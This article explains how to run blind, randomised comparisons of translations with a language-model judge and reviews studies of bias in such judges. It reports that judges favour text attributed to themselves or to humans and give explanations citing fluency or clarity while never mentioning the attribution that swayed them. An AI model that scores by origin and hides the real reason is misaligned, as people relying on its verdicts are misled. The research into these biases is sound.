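# Blind comparison of translations by a language model: hiding the origin and randomising order and labels

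## What it means to judge translations blind

In a blind comparison of translations, the judge sees several translations of the same text without the names of the people or systems that produced them. Researchers often ask human raters to work this way, but the judge can also be a language model. The model receives the text, the translations and a question such as which one is best, and it returns a choice, a ranking or a set of scores. Its answer should depend only on the translations, but it can also change with a name attached to a translation, the translation's position in the prompt or the letter that labels it.

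Suppose an editor has a sentence from a German short story, *Der Brief kam, als niemand mehr mit ihm rechnete*, and four English translations, one by a human translator and three by different language models, X, Y and Z. She asks another language model to rank the four. She pastes them into the prompt in the order they appear in her folder and labels them with letters as she goes.

| Origin | Translation | Slot | Label |
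|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | The letter came when everyone had given up on it. | first | Translation A |
| Model X | The letter arrived when no one was expecting it anymore. | second | Translation B |
| Model Y | The letter came when nobody was counting on it any longer. | third | Translation C |
| Model Z | By the time the letter arrived, no one was still waiting for it. | fourth | Translation D |

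The German sentence is the source text. The origin of a translation is the person, model or system that produced it, its slot is its place in the prompt, and its label is the letter, number or name that identifies it there. A reader could reasonably rank any of the four versions first, although "given up on it" is freer than the German, and "counting on it" is closer to relying than to expecting, which is what the German verb means here. When the choice is this close, something other than the wording can easily decide it.

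The editor may reveal a translation's origin herself by writing "Translation A (our in-house translator)". If she leaves the name out, the judge may still guess the origin from the text, for instance if a free translation looks like human work. The judge sees each translation's position and label in any case, since a prompt with four translations has to put them in some order and call each one something.

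Her arrangement has a further defect, which shows only when she uses it again. Suppose she runs 100 sentences through the same prompt, always with the human translator first and always as Translation A, and the human wins all 100. Perhaps the human translations were better. But a judge that favoured anything marked as human would have produced the same record. So would a judge that always picked the first slot, and so would one that always picked the letter A. In a simplified form, the score that a translation receives is a sum:

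score = quality + effect of origin + effect of slot + effect of label

With a fixed order, the human translator's score always includes the effects of the first slot and the letter A, and Model Z's always includes the effects of the fourth slot and the letter D. The editor sees only the total scores, so she can't separate these effects from the quality of the translations. Another thousand sentences would make the totals more precise but wouldn't help her separate them.

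### Pairs, lists and single scores

How much of this applies depends on how many translations the judge sees at a time.

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two translations and the judge picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Four translations make six pairs, or twelve prompts if the judge compares each pair in both orders. The editor then has to build a ranking from the wins, which may be circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X.

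Listwise judging puts three or more translations into one prompt and gets a whole ranking from it, so it needs few prompts. However, each prompt shows the judge only one of the possible orders, or permutations, of the translations. Four translations have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and nine have 362,880.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores each translation alone, next to the source text. Because the prompt contains no other translation, the judge has no first or last position to favour, and there is hardly any need for a label. A stated or guessed origin can still influence the score. The judge also cannot compare versions, so it may well give four competent translations of a short sentence the same score.

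### Blinding and randomisation

Two safeguards deal with these influences, and people often speak of them as one. Blinding hides from the judge who or what produced each translation. Randomisation assigns the order and labels by chance, so that they don't depend on a translation's origin, though the judge still sees which translation comes first and which is labelled A.

Hiding the origin of translations and randomising their order are separate steps, and an editor can do either without the other. If she deletes the names but always puts the human translation first, the comparison is blind, but a preference for the first position still looks like a preference for the human translator. If she shuffles the translations but labels one "Translation C (human translator)", position doesn't favour any origin over many comparisons, but any prejudice the model has about human work can still affect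 its judgment.

In the sum above, blinding removes the effect of origin, or at least the part that depends on an explicit statement. Randomisation leaves the effects of slot and label in every verdict but gives each origin the same average share of them, so they cancel when the editor compares averages over many sentences. These effects can still hide differences in quality. A judge that always picks the first slot would, under random order, give each of the four origins about 25 wins in 100, however good or bad their translations were.

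Randomising only the order of the translations leaves each label tied to either an origin or a position. If the human version is always "Translation A", wherever it appears in the prompt, it benefits from any bias the judge has towards the letter A. If the first translation is always "A", whatever its origin, no origin gains an advantage, but the editor cannot tell from the results whether the judge favoured the first position or the letter.

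The key is a record of which origin corresponds to each randomly assigned label and slot, and the judge does not see it. For example, the shuffle might put Model Y first as A, the human second as B, Model Z third as C and Model X fourth as D. If the judge answers "B, A, D, C", the editor needs the key to read this as human, Y, X, Z.

One objection to judging blind is that it withholds evidence a sensible judge would use. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations landed in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs in that year's round of a long-running annual competition. A judge that gave human work some credit in advance would often have been right. But the editor wants to know which of these four translations is best. If the judge marks the human version up because it is human, it repeats her own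 assumption and adds nothing to what she could already infer from the origin. She would also miss the exceptions. For English into Hindi, the organisers knew that their human translation was not up to standard, and a judge that trusted the origin would have had a reason to overlook this.

### Why medical trials hide the treatment from the assessor

Clinical trials also treat randomisation and blinding as separate safeguards. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so that the groups start out alike on average. This does not prevent bias when someone later measures the outcome. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes the usual worry that enthusiasm for a newer treatment can lead to better reported results in the group that received it, regardless of the treatment's actual effect. Trials therefore try to blind the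 people who assess outcomes. They also conceal the allocation, so that the people who enrol patients cannot find out the next assignment and steer a particular patient towards or away from it.

A trial of an online course for frail older adults, *A Home‐Based Online Psychoeducation Programme on Subjective Well‐Being Amongst Community‐Dwelling Older Adults*, used both. A computer generated the random sequence, sealed opaque envelopes hid the assignments, and the assessors did not learn who was in which group until after the follow-up. The participants inevitably knew their group, so the researchers told them not to mention it to the assessors.

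The parallel with translation is inexact because a trial randomises who gets the treatment, whereas the editor randomises only the positions and labels of translations that already exist. The closest she can come to concealed allocation is to decide on the texts, translations and criteria before she draws the order, and then keep that order.

Some trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so the difference between them can be measured. In 2012 Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues pooled 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. For each trial they calculated an odds ratio, the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds of failure without it, so a lower figure favours the treatment. The unblinded assessors' odds ratio was on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96),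 an exaggeration of 36%. At that average, a treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 under blinded assessment would have one of about 0.51 under unblinded assessment. Results varied widely between trials, and in some the unblinded assessors judged the treatment more harshly than the blinded ones.

Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% would have removed the difference between them. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that bias is absent, because even small errors can bias the result if they always go in the same direction. Most of the outcomes were also matters of judgement, such as whether a wound had healed, and so is the quality of a translation.

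The size of the effect is less settled than its direction. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of blinding. For assessors within the same trials (83 trials), they found a ratio of 0.86, an exaggeration of 14%, with moderate confidence. They describe the influence of blinding in general as modest, and note that MetaBLIND, a large earlier study, found no evidence of a difference between trials with and without it. None of these figures is an estimate for a language model, but the same design can be used to test one, by giving it the same items with and without the names.

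### How human raters of translations are blinded

Flückiger, Amrhein and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext*, had good reason to blind their raters, because both the authors and the eight professional translators who served as raters worked for Supertext, one of the two companies compared. They used 20 texts for each of four language directions. Raters saw the source text in a spreadsheet beside two columns labelled Translation A and Translation B, and for each segment, usually a sentence, they chose A, B or "equal". The authors randomly assigned the systems to the columns for each text and kept that order throughout the text so that it read naturally. They then counted which system had won more segments in each text. Supertext led in three directions, and DeepL led from English into Swiss German, by 13 texts to 5 with 2 ties.

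The authors assume no bias because the assignment was random and anonymous. This is mostly persuasive, but randomisation balances the columns only on average. If each text gets its own coin toss, 20 texts will split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. The raters may also have sometimes seen through the blinding. Supertext offered a Swiss variant of German and DeepL did not. Swiss spelling has no ß, so a rater who knew the products could have identified a column from one word and then known it for the rest of the text. If that happened, it did not make the raters obviously favour their employer, since Swiss German was the one direction in which they preferred DeepL.

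Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, ran a listwise version on 500 passages from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Sixteen raters, eight native speakers of Chinese and eight of Japanese, saw each passage with nine unlabelled Japanese translations in shuffled order. Eight came from language models and one from the published translation by Ito Sohei. Wang and Di hid the origins so that assumptions about what humans and models can do would not bias the scores. Ito's translation averaged 4.27 overall, against 3.64 for the models and 3.89 for the best of them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how current models compare.

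This blinding was also imperfect, because some of the eight student raters may have recognised Ito's translation. They had earlier selected and checked the passages using a bilingual edition that contains it. Recognition did not guarantee good marks, however. For readability, which only the Japanese raters scored, the students gave Ito 3.70, below some of the models, while the professors gave him 4.52. Blinding also does not remove differences in taste. In interviews, the professors said they wanted a register suited to a classic, while the students had looked for ease of reading.

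The raters in both studies worked only with the names hidden, so the results do not show how much the names would have influenced them. Clinical researchers have a simple way to check for leaks. In the *Study Protocol* for a trial of a capsule for slipped discs, the assessors guess each patient's treatment at the end, and the researchers compare the share of correct guesses with the 50% expected by chance. The editor could ask her judge to pick out the human translation among the four, where chance would give 25%.

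With a language model as judge, one thing becomes easier. No patient can let the secret slip in conversation, and whatever the editor tells the judge about the comparison is in the prompt, which she can read through before she sends it. The procedure is short:

1. Settle the source text, the translations and the criteria, and remove names, notes and formatting that reveal an origin.
2. Shuffle the translations so that every order is equally likely.
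3. Give them neutral labels that do not follow the origins.
4. Write down the key and keep it out of the prompt.
5. Send the judge the source text, the labelled translations and the question, and save the answer unaltered.
6. Use the key to turn the labels in the answer back into origins.
7. Repeat with other orders and combine the verdicts.

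## What happens when the judge is told who made a translation

To test whether a stated origin changes a verdict, a researcher keeps the text the same and changes only the stated origin. The editor could give her judge a sentence from Model X's translation, "The letter arrived when no one was expecting it anymore", with the note "translated by a human", and then give it the same sentence in a separate conversation with the note "translated by a language model". If the verdicts still differ over many repetitions, the difference must come from the note. Such a note is an attribution. Many papers call it a label, but unlike a neutral label such as "Translation B", it tells the judge who made the translation.

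For this sentence the first note is false and the second is true. A full experiment does the same with a human translation:

| | Attributed to a human | Attributed to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | true | false |
| Model X's translation | false | true |

The difference between the columns is the effect of the attribution, and the difference between the rows is the effect of the true origin, including any real difference in quality. If the editor used only true attributions, she would fill just two of the four cells and could not separate the two effects. If she used texts of only one origin, she could measure the effect of the attribution but not that of the true origin. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI disclosure have this limitation because they use only human-made items.

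### "Your own selection"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, ran the full design with ten language models as judges. They were studying self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above what its quality warrants. To remove the influence of prose style, they had the judges assess choices instead of prose. Each model received the same 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, covering events, characters, settings and style, and picked the 20 it found most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, which gave 300 selections. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier, which compared each selection with the five most similar ones, named the right model for 50.7% of them, against 10% by chance.

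In the first experiment, the same ten models scored all 300 selections blind, three times each, from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the constraints give each other meaning) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. The gap was statistically significant for Kimi K2.6 (1.09 points), GPT-5.5 (0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.51). Two models rated other models' selections significantly higher than their own, Grok 4.3 by 0.67 points and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 0.90.

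These raw gaps don't establish self-preference, because a model may simply have chosen well. Nearly every judge ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates an average effect while allowing for differences between groups. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + shift if the selection is the judge's own + severity of the judge + quality of the selecting model + quality of this selection + noise

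The estimated shift for a judge's own selections was +0.18. Removing Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their marks on two adjacent scores in every category, reduced it to 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). A judge that gives almost everything a 6 can appear to favour its own selections in such a calculation if the other judges mark those selections lower. The remaining eight judges still showed an effect only for originality, where they scored their own selections 0.13 lower.

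Removing two judges is open to objection, so the paper also reports an analysis that keeps all ten and lets the shift vary by judge. The average shift was again +0.18, but the confidence interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, and the standard deviation between judges was 0.41. The paper concludes that self-preference disappears with controls in place. A more cautious reading is that the judges had no demonstrable shared preference for their own selections, but some individual judges may still have had one.

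The second experiment added the attributions. For each judge, the authors formed 40 pairs of one selection of its own and one by another model. The judge's blind averages for the two had to lie within 0.25 of each other, and its marks in each category within one point. The prompt then presented one selection at a time and described it either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", without naming any model. Every selection appeared under both descriptions, and the judges scored each combination three times, 4,800 scorings in all. The averages were:

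| | Described as the judge's own | Described as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

A second mixed-effects model, which again allowed for the severity of each judge and the quality of each selection, reproduces these figures. The estimated score for another model's selection, correctly described, is 4.48. It rises by 0.43 if the prompt calls the selection the judge's own and by 0.02 if it really is, with a further adjustment of −0.01 if both are true. Of these changes, only the 0.43 differs significantly from zero. That increase was larger for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53) than for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29).

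The authors expected the figure for true origin, 0.02, to be near zero because they had matched the pairs on the judge's own blind scores, and they used it to check that the matching had worked. It adds no new evidence against self-preference, but it rules out a difference in content as the explanation for the 0.43.

The average also combines different habits. Chae and colleagues compared each judge's scores under the two descriptions with its own blind scores:

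| Judge | Change when described as its own | Change when described as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
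| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six judges raised their scores for selections they believed were their own and lowered their scores for the rest. DeepSeek and Claude only raised their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered the others, and Llama lowered both, but lowered the others more. Grok and the smaller Qwen model were unusual because they had scored their own selections well below those of other models in the blind round, yet the words "your own selection" raised the scores they gave.

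A further experiment tested whether the effect extended to ordinary prose, using 90 research proposals that the ten models had written. Another model first rewrote all of them in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. Expected effectiveness did not change significantly, and feasibility fell by 0.12. The true origin again made no significant difference. Since attribution can raise some marks and lower others, an editor who asks for separate marks for accuracy and style could see them move in opposite directions, which an overall score would partly hide.

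An editor can easily give the judge the same information as the phrase "your own" without using it. If she asks Model X for a translation and then, in the same conversation, asks it to compare that translation with three others, the model can see which one it wrote. Chae and colleagues have the same worry about systems in which a model repeatedly assesses and revises its own work. Starting a new conversation for the comparison removes this attribution.

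### The names of particular models

When the judge is given real model names, it can respond to a model's reputation as well as to whether the text is its own. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. The same three models then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the true names and with each of two sets of false names. They voted for the best post on each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

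Across the experiment, the name "Claude" raised posts' scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them. Gemini gave its own posts 45.3% of its votes when no names were shown, 11.3% when they appeared under its own name, and 51.4% when the prompt attributed them to Claude. Claude gave its own posts 46.7% of its votes without names, 60% under its own name, and 18.5% under the name Gemini.

A judge's preference for its own name cannot explain this, since Gemini gave lower scores to translations labelled with its own name. For Claude the explanation is less clear, because "Claude" was both the judge's own name and the favoured one. Chae and colleagues avoided real names for this reason. The study is also small, with ten titles and one kind of text.

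The votes moved by up to 50 percentage points, but the ratings by no more than 12. One would expect this gap when texts are close in quality. If a judge would give two translations 8.0 and 7.9, an attribution that adds 0.2 points to the second hardly changes the scores but reverses the choice. The editor's four versions of the letter sentence are similarly close, so asking only for the best one makes her result more sensitive to a stated origin.

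More recent models' scores moved much less in *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026). Popov took four of his own documents and changed only the file name, for example from "Document" to "Document from Claude" or "Document from Sergey". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored every combination 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10. Compared with a plain file name or the name Sergey, a model's name lowered the scores given by Sol by 0.09 and those given by Argon by 0.20, and raised those given by Sonnet by 0.12. The three judges had no common tendency to favour their own brand.

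The shifts for some individual documents were larger than these averages. Sonnet scored an extract from a book 0.56 lower under the name Claude than under its rivals' names, but an exam answer 0.75 higher. A judge that shows no effect on one text could therefore still be influenced by the name on the next. It is also hard to tell whether newer models are less susceptible, because a file name is a weaker hint than a sentence about authorship, and Popov's judges scored one document at a time.

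Popov's second study used 90 texts written by the three model families. All three judges now scored a text 0.11 to 0.13 points higher under a human name than under a model's name. When the file name was neutral, Sol and Argon also rated their own family's texts higher than expected, by 0.34 and 0.55, while Sonnet rated its own family's texts 0.28 lower than expected. This is a reason not to extend the blind result of Chae and colleagues to translations, because prose can reveal its origin in a way that a list of prewritten constraints may not.

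### "Human", "expert" and "AI"

The most common attribution for a translation is probably "human" or "machine". Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested this attribution on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt stated an invented origin, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." The researchers then swapped the attributions without moving the texts. When the prompt attributed the first story to a human and the second to a language model, GPT-4o chose the first in 78% of pairs. With the attributions swapped, it chose the first in 62%, a shift of 16 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83% and 61%. On factual answers, the swap shifted the two judges' choices by only 4 and 6 points.

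The authors use such shifts to rank attributions: expert, then human, then language model, then unknown source. The preference for human over machine is the best supported part of the ranking. The positions of "language model" and "unknown" are based on shifts of four or five points, which means four or five verdicts in each set of 100. "Expert" comes first because it gained 18 points against "unknown", while "human" gained 7, but this result comes from one judge on one set of questions, and the authors did not compare "expert" with "human" directly. However, a net shift can understate how many verdicts changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel.

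The judges also had to give a reason for each choice, and they cited clarity, fluency or completeness, never the attribution. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found preferences for "human" over "language model" of 7 to 45 points on stories, while at most 2% of explanations mentioned the origin. A general habit of leaving authors out doesn't explain this, because when the prompt called one author educated and the other uneducated, one of these judges, Qwen3-235B, mentioned it in 76% of its explanations of factual answers. An editor who reads her judge's reasons to check for this bias will probably find sensible remarks about wording, and she would learn more by swapping the attributions and asking again.

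In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked forty people and eight language models to rate how far they trusted answers to 150 health questions. They also looked for traces of the attribution inside the models. Each question had one answer by a professional and one by GPT-4o, and both were presented as "Human Authored" and as "AI-Generated". The people's average rating was 3.80 out of 5 under the human attribution and 3.67 under the AI one. All eight models shifted in the same direction, most of them significantly. Both people and models trusted GPT-4o's answers more, whatever the attribution.

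The researchers then measured attention in six open models. Attention weights determine how strongly each earlier token (a short piece of text) in the prompt feeds into the next step of the computation. Averaged per token, the attribution received more attention than the answer, and more when it read "human" than when it read "AI". The models were also less certain of their rating under the AI attribution, spreading their probability more evenly over the five possible scores.

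The attention measurements don't establish that the judges read the attribution instead of the answer. An answer is much longer than an attribution, so it can receive less attention per token and still more in total. When Sun and colleagues replaced the attribution with a meaningless tag, the tag received the most attention of all, although it contained no information about the author. They describe attention as a correlate, not a causal explanation. They recommend blind judging on the basis of the ratings, which are stronger evidence.

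The effect does not appear in every task. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People gave the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when they believed a human had written them and 2.53 when they believed an AI had. The models' ratings hardly changed, and no two attributions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

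One plausible reason is that a fallacy is either there or not, whereas judgements of trust and literary merit are less clear-cut, so a hint can sway them more easily. The shifts were larger for stories than for factual answers, which fits this explanation. Judging a translation involves both kinds of question. A missing "no longer" is an error whoever made the translation, but the judge's preference between "expecting" and "counting on" may be easier to influence.

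### Translations attributed to people and machines

No published experiment seems to have shown a language model the same translation labelled once as human work and once as machine work. The evidence on model judges comes from answers, stories, essays and proposals, so applying it to translations is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

Asscher and Glikson tested this with human readers in *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*. They showed 284 people a translation made for an immigrant worker dealing with someone more powerful. Everyone saw the same wording, but the attribution varied. Both translators and non-translators thought the translation less accurate and reliable when they believed a machine had made it. The situation was delicate, and the bias may be smaller for a product description.

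Readers also form beliefs about who made a translation when nobody tells them. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues had 15 keen readers compare human and machine translations of long extracts from recent novels. The readers guessed the origin correctly in only 17 of 30 comparisons, but they tended to prefer whichever version they believed to be human. This is weaker evidence that belief affects preference than randomly assigned labels would give, because a reader may like a version first and then conclude that a human wrote it. The readers favoured the human versions, while the language models that judged the same pairs favoured the machine ones, a difference that hiding the origin would not have removed.

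The editor could run the missing test with little effort. She could take 100 of her sentences and give the judge a human and a machine translation of each, first without attributions, then with true ones, and then with the attributions swapped. Keeping each pair in the same order across the three rounds would rule out position as the cause of a changed verdict. Repeating the first round would show how many verdicts change even when the judge is given the same input.

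### When origin matters

Publishers and readers can have good reasons to know where a translation came from, but these are not reasons to tell the judge. A publisher may have promised its author a human translator, or may need someone who can explain a disputed passage and take responsibility for it. Price and rights can also depend on the origin. Readers may value the information too. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, participants' trust was neutral when they knew nothing about a language model's involvement and positive when the researchers disclosed it, even for summaries that a model had written entirely.

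The editor also loses nothing by hiding the origin from the judge, because she can take it into account later. Suppose the blind scores are 5.6 for the human translation and 5.8 for Model Y's. She may decide that a difference of less than half a point does not justify replacing her translator, and choose the human version. Her preference is then explicit, and a colleague can disagree with it. If the judge is told the origins, its score for the human translation may already include a bonus, in which case applying her own rule would count the origin twice. She also does not choose how much the attribution affects the judge's score. Among the ten judges tested by Chae and colleagues, the gap between the two descriptions ranged from 0.19 to 0.65 points.

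Knowing the origin could sometimes help the judge find errors. A reviewer who knows that a text is machine translated may check names, pronouns and consistency of terms more closely, and a model might do the same. The editor can still get this benefit in a second round. She saves the blind verdict, reveals the origins and asks the judge to list specific errors, quoting the source and the translation for each. She can verify a mistranslated pronoun even if the judge looked for it only because it knew the origin. If the judge changes its ranking without finding a new error, she has reason to keep the blind ranking.

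## How a judge can still recognise a translation's origin

Deleting the name "Model X" from the prompt removes the stated origin, but the translation may still show who made it. Suppose the editor pastes the four answers into her prompt unedited. Model X's answer opens with "Here is the translation:" and puts the sentence in bold. Model Z's ends with a note on why the translation begins with a subordinate clause. The human translator's version is only the sentence, copied from a word processor. A judge could use these differences to tell the human translation from the machine ones without seeing any names.

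Some of these traces are only packaging, while others belong to the translation:

| Trace | Example | Can the editor remove it without changing the translation? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | "Here is the translation:", an offer to revise | Yes |
| Formatting | bold type, a line break after every sentence | Usually |
| Punctuation and spelling | long dashes, straight or curly quotation marks, "grey" or "gray" | Only in part, since readers notice them too |
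| Vocabulary and sentence structure | a habit of writing "no longer" where others write "not any more" | No |
| Published wording | a sentence from a well-known edition | No |

A model's habits of wording can persist across topics. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts on varied topics in Bemba and Aymara, two languages with little online text. They measured how many character sequences each text shared with its closest matches, on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude's Bemba texts scored 38.6 against its own other texts, 36.4 against Gemini's and 36.0 against GPT-4.1's. The gap is small, and the researchers expect it to be smaller in languages such as English, where models have more ways of saying the same thing.

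### Published translations that the judge may know

If the German story has already appeared in English, the judge's training data may include that translation. The judge could then identify the translator from the wording. This would affect famous books most. Some of the student raters may have recognised Ito's Japanese version of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and a model might too.

In *MITRA-Swarm*, Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared the output of two Sanskrit–English translation models with existing reference translations, which gives some evidence on whether models repeat known translations. Only 0.21% of one model's outputs and 0.70% of the other's were suspiciously similar to the reference. The matches they inspected were short sentences such as "He makes offering(s) to four deities", which two translators could easily produce independently.

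This is weak evidence about judging, because a model that doesn't reproduce a translation from memory may still recognise it on the page. Recognising a text is usually easier than reciting it. English versions of Sanskrit legal and ritual texts also circulate far less than a popular novel does.

As a rough check, the editor can give the judge the first halves of twenty sentences from the published translation and ask it to continue them, then do the same with twenty sentences from an unpublished translation by someone equally good. If the judge completes the published sentences nearly word for word and the others only loosely, it has memorised at least part of the book. Failure to complete the published sentences would be weaker evidence that it hasn't, for the reason just given. Using a translation that is unpublished or that appeared after the judge's training ended avoids the problem.

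### Recognition and familiarity

A trace matters only if it changes the verdict, and researchers have proposed two ways in which this could happen.

One possible explanation for self-preference is self-recognition, meaning that the judge favours a text because it can tell the text is its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed this in 2024, after finding that self-recognition and self-preference went together when models judged news summaries. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found the same pattern in answers to reading-comprehension questions. They asked a judge which of two answers was correct and, in a separate conversation, which one it had written. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, the two choices had a correlation of 0.63.

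The correlation doesn't settle which came first, since a judge might simply claim whichever answer it thought better.

A judge can also recognise a translation's origin by how familiar the text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a text is predictable to the model if the tokens that follow had high probabilities. Perplexity measures this and is low for predictable text. A model's own output naturally has some of the lowest perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues connected self-preference with perplexity in 2024. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) places that work among several studies in which judges favoured text to which they assigned high probability.

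Familiarity can affect a judgement even when the judge can't identify the translator, so it can influence more comparisons. It could favour a translation by a related model, or a human translation that the judge has memorised. It could also count against a good human translator who chooses an unexpected phrase. In the letter example, "when everyone had given up on it" may lose marks because it is less predictable than "when no one was expecting it anymore", and the judge could sincerely give fluency as the reason.

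### Self-preference in judging translations

Since a judge that ranks its own translation first may be right, a researcher needs another opinion on the same translations, preferably from people.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, collected human judgements of about 1,600 pairs of Chinese translations from English and as many from Russian. Six systems produced the translations, including Qwen2-72B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Three annotators for each language direction compared every pair for faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style. Two slightly later models, Qwen2.5-72B and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, also judged the translations. Both favoured translations from their own series more than the human annotators did, on all three criteria and in both directions.

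This is the most direct evidence of self-preference in translation, because the human verdicts provide a control for quality. The size of the preference is hard to state, since the paper shows the result in a chart without giving numbers. Ties may also account for part of the preference. The annotators called 601 of 1,574 English–Chinese pairs equally fluent, and GPT-4o agreed with only 2.2% of those verdicts. A judge that almost never declares a tie will pick every system's translations more often than people do, including those of its own series. Gao and colleagues also compared the two judges with other language models. Ties are less of a problem in that comparison for fluency and style, because the other models seldom declared them either.

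*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language-services company RWS, reports a much smaller effect. A model translates an English sentence into one of 29 languages and then, in a separate request, translates the result back into English. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each score how well the final English preserves the original meaning, from 1 to 5. The benchmark measures self-preference by comparing each judge's score with the average of the other two for the same text. Judges gave models from their own company an extra 0.025 points (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.028). Most of this came from the Google judge. When the judge and the translator were the same model, the difference was 0.035 points.

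The other two judges serve as the control for quality. The effect is too small to change most rankings, but this task gives the judges little room to favour a style. They receive only the English back-translation, not the Finnish or Nepali translation, and their instructions tell them to ignore wording, register and style as long as the meaning is preserved. An editor who asks which version reads best gives the judge much more room for stylistic preference.

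Bhardwaj and colleagues report a larger gap, but their design doesn't separate self-preference from leniency. Their system translates Sanskrit verses with models from Google's Gemma family. A Gemma judge and GPT-4o-mini scored the translations by MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which a rater marks each error and deducts points by severity. In this version, a translation starts at 100 and loses 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Across twelve variants of the system, the Gemma judge's scores were between 1.9 and 6.8 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's. The largest difference equals a little more than one major error per verse.

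The paper calls this self-preference. However, every translation came from a Gemma model, so a judge that was more lenient overall would have produced the same gap. Having both judges also score translations by a GPT model or a person would have distinguished self-preference from general leniency. Selection may also have widened the gap, which was 2.8 points for a single draft and 6.8 when the system wrote five drafts and kept the best. If the Gemma judge chose the best draft, as it does elsewhere in the system, it would tend to choose drafts it had overrated.

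Xu and colleagues studied translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Each of three models wrote source texts, all three translated them, and the model that wrote the texts ranked the translations. Every model ranked itself first. Claude gave its own translations an average rank of 1.12, where 1 is best, and those of the other two about 1.46 and 1.51. A model may rank itself first both because it favours its own translations and because it writes source texts that it finds easy to translate.

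To see how much the source texts contributed, the researchers replaced the judge with MetricX-QE, a translation metric unrelated to the three models. They measured how much better a model ranked on its own test than on the tests made by the other two:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the source texts, metric judges | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model writes the source texts and judges | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

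Judging seems to have added a lot of bias for Claude and very little for GPT-4.1. These figures control only loosely for quality, since each model's test used different source texts and therefore different translations. Xu and colleagues also found self-preference when the models judged translations of human-written texts, which is closer to the editor's situation. They chose less common languages because all three models score almost perfectly on common ones, so their scores differ too little to reveal a bias. Any bias in German–English translation would therefore be hard to measure, but it could still exist.

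### Better, biased or unsure

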